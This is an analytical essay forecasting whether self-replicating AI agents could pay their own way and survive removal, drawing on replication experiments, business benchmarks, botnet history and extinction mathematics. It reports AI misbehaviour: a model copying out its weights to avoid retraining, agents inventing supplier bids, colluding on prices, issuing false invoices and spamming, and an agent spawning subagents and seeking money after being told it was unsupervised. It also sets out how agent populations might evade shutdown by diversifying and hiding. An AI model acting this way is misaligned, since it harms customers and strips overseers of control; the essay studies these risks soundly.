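A result is strong evidence for a claim only if it would be unlikely if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's odds before the result by this ratio gives its odds after the result.

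Before Palisade's test, a forecaster might have given a 50% chance to the claim that existing AI models can break into a weak server and install a working model there. Allowing for errors in the experiment, a success like Claude's has perhaps a 95% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The result is therefore 19 times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the forecaster's probability from 50% to 95%.

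The forecast that a self-sustaining agent will exist by the end of 2028 might start at 10%. A laboratory success in 2026 was very likely if such an agent is coming, say 95%, but also likely if not, say 80%, because models were rapidly improving at programming anyway and the targets were easy. The ratio of these probabilities is only about 1.2, which raises the forecast to 12%. These inputs are illustrative, but the difference between the two claims would remain under most reasonable alternatives.

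With the same numbers, a failure would have been more informative than the success. A failure had a 5% chance if a self-sustaining agent is coming and a 20% chance if not, so it would have cut the forecast from 10% to under 3%. A forecaster who would have dismissed a failure because better models were on the way should not treat the success as strong evidence.

Even an expected result can arrive surprisingly early. Someone who expected success rates like Claude's in 2028 has learned that progress is faster than they thought, and should bring the rest of their forecast forward. But they should make that adjustment only once. The Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic results came within five months of one another and share a cause, the general improvement in AI agents, so after the first, the others were less surprising. If the forecaster judged that each result alone doubled the odds, treating all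 three as independent would raise a 10% forecast to 47%, mostly by counting the same progress three times.

### Ability, inclination and survival

All these experiments measured ability, because a person told the agent what to do. AISI reserves the word "self-replication" for models that copy themselves without explicit prompting, and by the end of 2025 it had no evidence of any model trying this.

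Refusals give some indirect evidence about inclination, but they vary widely with the setting. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of runs against Palisade's first target, none against the second and 78% at the third stage. Describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test could also overcome a refusal. In another experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. A single figure for a model's inclination to replicate would therefore be misleading. If a person releases an agent on purpose, the model's inclination matters much less, because the person supplies the goal and can choose a model that won't refuse.

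The success rates record whether a copy started or how many machines the agent reached, but not how long the copies would last once somebody tried to remove them. Jessica Ji's assessment, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed", fits this evidence fairly well. The demonstrations make it hard to defend a probability of zero for agents that run on stolen machines. A much higher estimate would require evidence about defended networks, which tests on weak and simulated targets can't provide.

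The copying experiments provide even less evidence that agents could support themselves financially, because none of the copies had to earn money. An agent that can install itself on a new server in an hour still has to pay rent on that server.

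## Estimating whether an agent can pay its way

Rent on a server is only one of an agent's bills. Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as

E[R] ≥ C

where E[R] is the average revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week, and C is the full cost of running it for that period. They divide C into five parts:

- inference, the computation the model does each time it produces text;
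- outside tools and services that the agent pays to use;
- servers and storage;
- transaction fees on cryptocurrency payments;
- failures and retries.

Failures are the easiest cost to underestimate, because clients pay only for successful jobs and that income must also cover the failed ones. The cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) reports results for 30 programming tasks. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its maximum effort setting solved 40% of them for $1,575, or about $131 per solved task. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved only 28%, but for $376, or about $45 per solved task. If clients paid $60 per solved task, an agent would make money with GPT-6 Astra, despite its lower success rate, and lose money with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

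That comparison assumes that a failure costs only the wasted computation. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of research on what agents cost and achieve, points out that a cheaper run can raise the total bill if it leads to more rework. On tasks that suit the models, though, costs can be very low. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on website programming tasks. The 63 runs cost $75 in total and 58 succeeded, so each success cost $1.29.

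### A worked budget

The imaginary freelance programmer in the LessWrong essay charges $40 for a job and spends $30 doing it, so it covers its costs only if clients pay for at least three in four jobs (0.75 × $40 = $30). In general, the minimum share of jobs that clients must pay for is the cost of a job divided by its price.

Meeting the condition on average doesn't guarantee survival. If the first client doesn't pay, the agent has $20 left, which is too little to attempt another job. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 10% chance of having to stop after its first job. If it gets through the first job, a later run of unpaid jobs can still leave it with too little to continue. The table assumes that each job has the same, independent chance of earning the $40, and that the agent keeps working as long as it can afford to.

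| Jobs that clients pay for | Average profit per job | Fails on the first job, starting with $50 | Ever runs out, starting with $50 | Ever runs out, starting with $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $0 | 25% | Certain | Certain |
| 80% | $2 | 20% | 61% | 30% |
| 90% | $6 | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| 95% | $8 | 5% | 7% | 0.1% |

An agent that only breaks even on average will eventually go broke, however much money it starts with. If it does better than that, a modest reserve makes it much more likely to last. Somebody could also spend $1,000 to start 20 agents with $50 each, and if the agents succeed 90% of the time, about 16 of them should last. For the existence claim, early bad luck therefore matters much less than whether any agent can comfortably exceed the 75% success rate needed to break even.

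The budget leaves out the cost of finding work. If the agent wins one bid in ten and spends $1 on computation for each bid, each job it wins costs another $10. The 90% agent's average profit of $6 then becomes a loss of $4.

### Freelance projects

The best evidence on whether clients would accept an agent's work comes from Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, floor plans and data analysis. The average price was $633 and the median $200. AI agents received the original brief and files, and three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

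In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

At the average project price, an agent with a 15.8% success rate would earn about $100 per attempt. The researchers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computation per project. An agent earning $100 per attempt would lose $50 each time if it always spent the full allowance, but would make $40 if it spent $60 on average. The $100 estimate may be too high. The best agent of 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, $1,720 out of $143,991, because the projects it completed paid less than average. If Fable 5's completed projects paid less by the same proportion, it would earn about $48 per attempt.

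A real agent, however, could choose its jobs. In the 2025 tests, the successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for interactive charts. The Center for AI Safety also found that projects that take people longer were no harder for the models, so an agent might do well by seeking large jobs of a kind it is good at. Qu and colleagues rely on this index and on $OneMillion-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of the economic value of agents' work, for their claim that agents can cover their costs on a range of tasks. That claim can be true even with an 84% failure rate across the whole index.

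To choose well, an agent has to assess accurately whether its work is good enough, and current models do this poorly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a leading model and tested it on finished projects. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%, so people had rejected at least about 65% of the projects the judge approved. An agent that relied on such a judge to check its work would disappoint most of its clients, and on a freelance website their reviews would make the next job harder to win.

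Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that an agent could do a freelancer's whole job. The index excludes work that involves talking to the client.

Qu and colleagues cite a developer's post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 within a week. Running the agent continuously for a week at the reported cost of a dollar an hour would cost $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. The agent earned less than ten cents a post, and one week is too short to show that readers or advertisers would keep paying.

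### Simulated vending machines

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on one project at a time, while Vending-Bench, from the start-up Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can run a business for months without losing track of it. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock its machine, decided to close the business and, when it was still charged fees, sent an emergency email calling them unauthorised.

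Later models have done much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, handling dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 over five runs in July 2026, the highest score at the time. The simulation charges $100 per million output tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, so the agent finished well above break-even after paying for computation. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000.

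Some of that success came from methods that might not keep working. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented bids from rival suppliers. A real supplier could check such a claim or stop dealing with the agent.

The agent may also be competing with much simpler software. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on managing a network of vending machines, where each restocking visit costs money. Four did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for ordering stock, and such a program costs almost nothing to run.

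### Real shops

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. Its first trial was a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which led to AI-run shops and cafés within about a year, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase lost money through mistakes and discounts that customers exploited. The second phase went better, but the researchers had changed the model, instructions, tools and roles together, so nobody can tell which change helped. By August 2025 the company had seven machines with more than $14,000 in total sales, which Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) distinguishes from profit.

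In April 2026 an agent called Luna took over a gift shop in San Francisco with $100,000 in the bank. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000 after about four months, while etailment's German report *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) says just over $60,000 was left after five, implying a loss of about $40,000. The larger loss looks more plausible. Revenue was about $20,000, so a $40,000 loss would mean the shop spent about $60,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month accounts for $37,500 of that, leaving only about $22,500 for stock and the wages of three employees, unless Andon Labs paid some of those bills separately.

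A shop is a harsh test for an agent that could work entirely online, because a shop has to cover rent and wages. But the computing bill alone was about $20,000, according to etailment, and Andon Labs paid it. Even if the premises, staff and stock had been free, Luna's revenue would only just have covered the cost of running the model. A cheaper model might change this, since five months at a dollar an hour would cost about $3,600, but it would have to run the shop equally well.

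The company's café in Stockholm has a similar problem. Its agent, Mona, at first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Mona had spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 of food and drink. Mona's orders included 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee suggested that the agent lost track of earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model could take in. Spending later reached about $38,000 against $9,000 in revenue, according to *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, a report by the Israeli site ynet. Andon Labs then switched Mona to GPT-5.5, which ordered less. But demand was still low in November, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn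 a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

These shops are weak evidence that agents can't make money, because Andon Labs can tolerate losses and runs them to learn how agents behave. They are better evidence of how much of the work people still do.

| Test | Costs it leaves out | Help from people |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Finding clients, marketplace fees, revisions | Freelancers supplied complete briefs and files, and researchers set up the software |
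| $OneMillion-Bench | Finding work and moving between services | Researchers supplied the tasks |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Buying a machine, identity checks | Researchers supplied the machine and the first $500 |
| Anthropic's office machine | Finding a site and customers | Andon Labs installed the machine, and researchers redesigned the agent after it lost money |
| San Francisco shop | The model's bill, which Andon Labs pays | Founders arranged the lease, three employees run the shop, and Andon Labs steps in over labour law |
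| Stockholm café | Raising the money to start | Baristas make and serve everything, and correct bad orders |

Entrepreneur reports that an employee in San Francisco told the New York Times, "You can’t have an AI boss with no humans". If an agent had to hire someone for every correction, the wages would be part of C, and none of these tests counts those wages in full.

### Crypto agents and the value of attention

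An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet avoids some of these problems. Whoever has the wallet's key controls the money, so the agent doesn't need a bank account in a person's name. Qu and colleagues list services that sell access to models for cryptocurrency, and some cloud companies now accept it too. Truth Terminal, the chatbot with its own social-media account, is the best-known agent with its own wallet, and the BBC has called it a crypto millionaire.

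An agent's money can come from customers, donors or people who buy a token hoping that its price will rise. Only money from customers shows that the agent can do work worth more than it costs. The joke currencies that fund most crypto agents have value mainly because they attract attention. Qu and colleagues don't break down the income of Truth Terminal or the agents on Spore.fun by source. Without that breakdown, these cases show that an agent can hold money but aren't good evidence that it can support itself through its work.

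Selling tokens could still keep an agent running. If the agent costs a dollar an hour to run, a single windfall of $100,000 would last more than 11 years with no further income. Whether that makes it self-sustaining depends on how the forecaster treats gifts and speculation. The question about a single agent set out earlier excludes gifts, betting and trading, but it also needs a rule on whether selling a newly created token counts as a sale to a willing customer.

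Token income is a much better argument for the existence of self-sustaining agents than for their prevalence. The first chatbot with a wallet was a novelty, but thousands of them would have to compete for the same speculators. If the agents that reproduce on Spore.fun get most of their income from token sales, competition there will favour whatever attracts buyers, which may have little to do with useful work.

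### Better models, lower prices

Better models succeed more often, as the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index shows, and they can cost less for the same work. In Kryukov and Petrov's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 matched the accuracy of Claude Opus 5 at a lower price. If an agent could keep charging $40 per job while its costs fell from $30 to $5 per job, it would break even if it were paid for only one job in eight.

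The agent probably couldn't keep charging $40, because everyone else can buy the better model too, and in a competitive market the price of a job tends towards the most efficient seller's cost. Mazeika and colleagues measure this effect with "autoflation", which is how far the cost of their 240 projects falls when buyers use the cheapest acceptable worker, human or AI, for each one. If the price of a job fell to $6, an agent with costs of $5 would need clients to pay for 83% of its jobs, up from the original 75%. Progress therefore helps an agent most when the agent can do something that few others can yet do, and that advantage may be brief.

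Vending-Bench suggests that competition can reduce an agent's income. In a version where agents compete on the same street, Claude Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, according to TechFeed, compared with its average of $11,182 alone. The size of the drop means little because it comes from only one round against one set of rivals. The agents tried to prevent a price war. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400.

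Identity checks raise an agent's costs or shut it out of markets. In Sweden, almost every business step requires a person to confirm their identity through an app called BankID, ynet reports, and Mona can't get an account. Freelance websites can ban sellers they identify as machines. Websites where agents hire people already exist, and an agent could hire a person to get through such checks, but it would have to pay that person and trust them with an account it depends on.

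Customers can also cheat the agent. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt. Qu and colleagues also warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an instruction to transfer its money. If each job had a 1% chance of emptying the agent's wallet, an otherwise profitable agent would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 jobs.

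Rising prices for computing power could also make it harder for agents to pay their way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Import AI, argues that smarter models will make computing power more expensive because each chip can do more valuable work. If one H100, a chip widely used for AI, could do the job of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year. That is about $29 an hour, roughly 15 times the current price of about $2.

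An agent as good as that engineer could afford the higher rent, but would have little left over. An agent running an older model would pay the same rent but do work worth far less. So the progress that makes some agents profitable could bankrupt others. Patel expects the shortage to end once robots can build chips and data centres cheaply. Until then, models that do the same job with less computation could offset part of the rent increase. Falling costs are still a reasonable assumption for a forecast to 2028, but they aren't guaranteed.

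### Why would anyone pay an agent without an owner?

Suppose two agents use the same model and sell the same work, but a company owns one and nobody owns the other. The company can sign contracts, pass identity checks, give refunds and send a person to help when the agent gets stuck. A dissatisfied client can also sue the company. The ownerless agent has to compensate for lacking these advantages, most obviously with a lower price. It can charge less because it needs only to cover its costs and keep a reserve, while the company also wants a profit.

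How much that saves depends on how much the company's help is worth. Suppose an attempt costs $30 and the ownerless agent gets paid for 80% of its jobs. It has to charge $37.50 to break even. If the company spends another $1 per job on supervision and raises the success rate to 95%, its cost per paid job is about $32.60. Even with a 10% profit, it can charge about $36, which makes it cheaper as well as safer. But the company's advantage shrinks as agents become reliable without supervision. If the ownerless agent could reach 95% by itself, it would need to charge only about $31.60, and a client who cared only about price would choose it.

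Some clients might not notice whether an agent has an owner. On a website where sellers are anonymous, a buyer who wants a logo may judge only the price and the reviews. The company that runs the website has more reason to care, because it has to deal with complaints and fraud. Ownerless agents also may not remain the only sellers with low prices, since a company trying to win customers can sell at a loss for years and an agent with $50 can't.

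An ownerless agent would have a clearer advantage in work that companies refuse to do. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent aiming for steady revenue might find that spam, phishing or other illicit work pays better than honest work. Criminal customers have little need to be able to sue a seller, and may prefer one with no owner for the police to question. An agent could also avoid most of its computing bill by running on hijacked machines. Either choice would make it easier to break even, but would give companies and governments a stronger reason to remove the agent.

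## Estimating whether it would outlast removal

An agent that copies itself is harder to remove than one that lives on a single server. Qu and colleagues write the condition for a line of copies to last as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left side is the rate at which new working copies start, and the right side is the rate at which other people remove them. The condition is correct on average, but a line with only a few copies can still lose all of them by chance.

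### Copies against removals

Suppose every copy has a fixed, independent chance each day of starting another copy, and another such chance of being removed. Let R be the average number of new copies that one copy starts before someone removes it. If R is 1.2, there are on average 1.2 new copies for every removal, so the chance that the next event is a new copy is 1.2/2.2, or 55%, and the chance that it is a removal is 45%.

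Call q the chance that a line started by one copy eventually dies out. Either someone removes the copy before it makes another, or it makes a second copy and both of their lines die out later. Therefore

q = 1/2.2 + (1.2/2.2) × q²

which gives q = 1/1.2, or 83%. A line that starts with ten copies dies out only if all ten of their separate lines do, and the chance of that is 0.83 multiplied by itself ten times, or 16%. For n starting copies the chance is 1/Rⁿ, a formula that Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, apply to diseases that have just reached people.

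If R is below 1, the line always dies out. When R is 0.9, the first copy leads to 0.9 further copies on average, those lead to 0.81, and so on. The average total is 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten copies including the first.

| Average new copies per removal (R) | Dies out, starting with 1 copy | Starting with 10 | Starting with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.05 | 95% | 61% | 9% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 16% | 0.01% |
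| 2 | 50% | 0.1% | Practically 0% |

Survival therefore depends heavily on luck when there is a single escaped copy, but once there are 50, it depends much more on whether R stays above 1.

Most lines that die out do so early. *Extinction times for a birth-death process with weak competition* (Sagitov and Shaimerdenova, 2012) gives the chance that a line has died out by any given time. If R is 1.2 and the average copy lasts a day, 81% of lines started by one copy are gone within ten days, which is nearly all of the 83% that will ever die out. The surviving lines average about 39 copies each by then, compared with about seven across all lines, including those that died out. Someone who saw only the survivors would estimate R at nearly 1.4. News reports about a spreading agent would have the same bias, because nobody reports on the lines that vanished in the first week.

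Real populations also can't grow indefinitely. Sagitov and Shaimerdenova account for this by making losses more frequent as copies compete with one another. Extinction then becomes certain, but it can take an extremely long time. Under the same assumptions, their formulas imply that a population that levels off at around 50 copies would last about a year and a half on average. At around 100 copies it would last for decades, and at 1,000 it would last longer than the sun.

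### Why the rates would change

The model assumes that R stays the same while copies are few, but defenders would try to lower it. A few copies might escape notice, but thousands would draw complaints from customers, victims and hosting companies. If the agent spreads by breaking into machines, it also loses targets whenever owners fix the weakness it exploits.

Developers are preparing faster responses. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" since its agents broke into Hugging Face. These procedures could stop agents on OpenAI's own machines, but not copies that run another company's model elsewhere.

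Removals aren't independent either. If ten copies rent the same model, the provider can stop them all at once by closing their accounts. If there is a 10% chance each month that one such action ends the whole line, the line has only a 28% chance of lasting a year, however fast it copies itself.

Agents can push R back up by adapting. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. Each agent tries to solve the problems it meets, and useful changes can accumulate over generations because the agents that spread best leave more descendants. Adaptation might even rescue a line that would otherwise die out.

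Breban and Schneider (2024), in *Emergence failure of early epidemics*, calculated the chance of such a rescue for diseases. When useful changes are rare, it is roughly

m × (1 − 1/R_new) / (1 − R_old)

where m is the chance that one copy adapts before its removal. Suppose m is 1 in 1,000 and the change raises R to 1.2. A line that starts with an R of 0.9 has about a 0.16% chance of adapting and then lasting, and one that starts at 0.5 has about 0.03%. Over 1,000 separate releases, the chance that at least one line lasts is 81% in the first case and 28% in the second. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.5 is therefore well worth the effort, even though every unadapted line would have died out anyway.

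A long run of failures is only partly reassuring. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated a disease that needed several changes before it could spread well. In one example, it reached people 6,173 times before it took off, and only 0.16% of the outbreaks had more than two cases. The comparison with agents is loose because mutations aren't deliberate, while an agent could make several changes at once on purpose. That might shorten the wait, but the agent could also break its own software.

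### The record of worms and botnets

Worms and botnets are the closest precedents, because people have been trying to remove them for decades. The Morris worm of 1988 reportedly infected 10% of the internet (Griffioen, 2022, *Cyber Threat Intelligence*), and administrators cleared it within days.

Mirai, which hijacked cameras and home routers in 2016, lasted much longer. It doubled every 76 minutes in its first hours, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. Infections peaked at 600,000 in late November 2016 and fell to about 100,000 three months later, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. By then its source code was public and other people were building their own versions. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that Mirai-based attacks were still the third most common type of network-flooding attack in early 2025, even though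 the authorities had charged the original creators.

That record isn't evidence of a self-sustaining population. In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, Griffioen analysed 300 million attempted break-ins on 7,500 decoy devices and concluded that Mirai and its variants would die out if people stopped restarting them. A line with an R below 1 can look permanent if people keep restarting it. At an R of 0.9, for example, 100 fresh starts a day would lead to 1,000 infections a day for as long as the starts continued.

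Individual botnets of this kind are often short-lived. *Disposable Botnets* (Tanabe, Watanabe and colleagues, 2022) reports 36 months of data in which around 70% of the servers that controlled bots or distributed the malware were active for five days or less. In long-term tests of 50 samples, the researchers saw no attempt to move the bots to a new control server before the connection was lost. The attackers built new botnets from scratch instead.

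Emotet also depended on people. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year, as eggsyntax points out. It could return because some of the people who knew how to rebuild it were still free.

The best counterexample is Mozi, malware that appeared in 2019 and spread between household devices without a central server. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that shut it down on infected devices, and many people thought Mozi was finished. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025 (*MoZombie*). They saw no new versions and no new instructions from an operator, and the newest weakness Mozi exploited dated from 2022.

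Mozi's infections last a median of 10.4 hours and a mean of 48.8 hours, so the botnet needs roughly 4,000 to 6,000 new infections a day to stay the same size. Some of these are probably devices being reinfected after a restart. A few devices stay infected far longer, including 83 that were active throughout the measurements and helped keep the network connected. Mozi shows that software can outlast a removal attempt without adapting, as long as people keep connecting vulnerable devices to the internet.

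Conficker, a worm, infected millions of Windows computers from 2008. Its operators abandoned it after defenders took over its control channel, but nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). Even a shrinking population can last for years if each infection is slow to disappear. For instance, if R is 0.9 and the average copy lasts a month, 200 copies would dwindle to about 60 after a year. That would still meet the threshold of 50 in the population question set out earlier, even though the population was certain to die out.

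The table applies that question's main test to the five programs, ignoring the fact that none of them was an AI agent.

| Program | What reduced it | Did people keep it going? | Lasted a year after removal began, without help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Administrators cleaned their machines | No | No |
| Conficker | Defenders cut off its operators, and owners slowly cleaned or replaced computers | Only at first | Yes |
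| Mirai | Infections fell after the peak, and police caught its creators | Yes, many separate groups | No |
| Emotet | Police seized servers and arrested people | Yes | No |
| Mozi | An update shut down infected copies | Not since the 2023 shutdown, as far as researchers can tell | Yes |

Two out of five is 40%, but this is a poor base rate because all five are famous for spreading widely. Ordinary malware also persists more easily than an AI agent, because it can run on a cheap router and doesn't need a model.

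### Would anyone be able to switch it off?

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR analysed agents that start from leaked, stolen or published weights, acquire money and computing power, and multiply outside human control. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population becoming large, and concluded that removing it might be impractical if the copies were spread over many hidden groups of machines. In the model, hiding lowers the removal rate, and halving that rate raises R as much as doubling the copying rate.

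METR nevertheless gave replication a lower priority as a threshold for dangerous AI. The argument for this is that a population of agents could be hard to remove and still not cause a catastrophe. The harm depends on what the agents can do, and some abilities, such as speeding up AI research or helping to design weapons, would be dangerous even in a system that never left its developer's computers. The lower priority is therefore not evidence that removal would be easy.

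*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that no party could enforce a shutdown across all the organisations involved, and that copies might keep running after their owner thought they were retired. Air and colleagues similarly write that there would be no "single off switch". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and claims that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably.

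This last claim doesn't follow from the lack of an off switch. Mirai had none that worked everywhere, and it still lost five-sixths of its infections in three months. Enough separate removals can bring R below 1. There is still little evidence that AI agents could withstand this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged in February that the gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence was large, partly because models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the replication experiments described earlier did not test whether agents could survive attempts to remove them.

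eggsyntax is more hopeful about removal than METR, at least for the first such agents. The essay lists several groups that could act: hosting companies can shut down servers, model providers can refuse to serve the agents, financial companies can cut off funds, and security researchers can exploit flaws in the agents' own software. In a later discussion the same writer called model providers a very powerful point of intervention while only a few companies sold models good enough for long tasks. The writer also expected many lineages to go extinct, as they do in nature, and thought the outcome would depend partly on whether the average change helped or harmed a copy.

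Some readers replied that a varied population could switch between providers or fall back on published models, so no one company could stop it. The essay accepts that removal could become much harder, or even impossible, once evolution is under way. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. Defenders can end most of the copies with one decision while they all depend on the same few models, but may have to find each lineage separately once the copies have diversified.

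METR's analysis is about agents that control their own weights, while eggsyntax's essay is mainly about scaffold replicators, so both could be right.

| | Scaffold replicator | Weight replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Making a copy | Transferring the files takes about a second | Took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests |
| Where a copy can run | Almost any server, if it has access to a model | Only on machines powerful enough for the model |
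| Who could stop many copies at once | The model's provider | A hosting company, if many copies share it |
| Effect of better published models | More providers to choose from | More machines that can run a capable model |

Scaffold replicators can copy faster than weight replicators, but they are more likely to disappear together. Defenders may have to find weight replicators one machine at a time. The advantage that providers give defenders is shrinking, because many companies can host a published model and the best of these models are only months behind the closed ones. Air and colleagues expect containment to become much harder once replication works on cheap hardware.

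Governments would have more drastic options. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet and the use of specialised AI against a rogue system. These are responses to an imminent catastrophe, and no government would cause a continent-wide blackout to stop an agent that sends spam. A population that does only moderate harm might therefore last because removing it completely would be more burdensome than tolerating it, as is already the case with some computer viruses.

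Once a population has reached 50 copies, a forecaster can estimate its chance of lasting a year by multiplying the chance that R stays above 1 after defenders respond by the chance that no single action ends the whole line. Suppose R has a 30% chance of staying above 1, somewhat below the 40% from the famous worms and botnets. If a scaffold replicator faces a 10% chance each month of a shutdown that ends every copy, it has a 28% chance of avoiding one for a year, so its chance of lasting the year is 30% of 28%, or about 8%. A weight replicator with a monthly risk of 1% would have a chance of about 27%. Both inputs are guesses, and 30% is probably too high for agents that have to pay for their computing power. The estimates also leave out populations that last a year while slowly shrinking, as Conficker did.

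## Judging whether anyone would start one

The estimates of how long a population would last assume that 50 copies are already running, so they don't cover how the first one starts. A person might release an agent on purpose, a criminal might build one for profit, or an agent with some other job might begin to gather money and computing power without being told to. A forecaster should estimate the likelihood of each separately, because a measure that stops one may not stop another. The threat of prosecution may deter a hobbyist, for example, but a criminal has already accepted that risk, and an agent can't be prosecuted.

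### Releasing an agent on purpose

When an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, curiosity or a wish for publicity can be reason enough to try. The most openly advertised attempt is Automaton, a Conway Research project. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, a Portuguese report, describes an agent that starts with a cryptocurrency wallet and has to cover all its running costs from it. The agent can put some of any profit into a wallet for a copy of itself. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, reacted sharply, apparently worried that such a project builds something like a survival instinct into an AI.

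Pplware gives no figures for what any copy has earned or how long one has lasted. Nobody has confirmed a success in the nine months since the announcement, even though one would be excellent advertising for Conway Research. This is mild evidence that the agents have not earned enough to cover their costs.

Other experimenters have published results. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350 in cash and unlimited use of the model. The app gained five users and no new revenue, and the experiment cost $447. About $100 of that came from the agent's cash, and the rest was presumably the charge for using the model.

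A longer trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), went no better. Seven agents built on different models each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and they earned nothing. Together they used about $2,800 of computation and spent another $360, for a total of roughly $450 per agent. At that rate, an agent paying all its own bills would have spent its $300 in two days. Most agents chose to sleep more than half the time, one of them for over 40 hours straight.

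Three days is very little time to find customers, so this is weak evidence about what an agent could earn with more time. It is better evidence of the legal risk. One agent sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done, and another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a web forum and spammed them. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, but someone who released the same agent and left it unsupervised might be questioned by the police about them. That risk is probably a stronger deterrent than the cost.

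In OhmyNews' Korean report *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*, a developer who goes by Vechen claims to have told several leading models in November 2026 that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission to act. One of them, Gemini 4 Neon, reportedly checked the bank balance and when its subscription would run out. It then opened a cryptocurrency wallet, started about 40 subordinate agents and entered online contests for AI systems, winning about $5 in 30 hours.

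That is 17 cents an hour, about a sixth of the reported cost of running MiniMax-M2.5 and probably a much smaller share of the cost of running 40 agents. The account also relies on Vechen's own report. Nobody told the model to survive, but Vechen had connected it to software that lets agents schedule their own work and rewrite their own code, and the news that its owner was dead was a strong hint to try.

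How the experiment ended is unclear. OhmyNews takes Vechen to mean that the agent stopped after losing its internet and cloud connections. But Vechen's English words, "none of it worked", could also mean that cutting those connections failed to stop the agent. The second reading would make this a much more important case, so a forecaster should look for server records before giving that reading any weight.

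People are willing to try, and the chance of further attempts by the end of 2028 is close to 100%. Fewer people will give up control completely. Bottleneck Labs set a time limit in advance, and even Vechen eventually tried to end the experiment. The uncertainty about deliberate release is whether an attempt would succeed.

### Building one for crime

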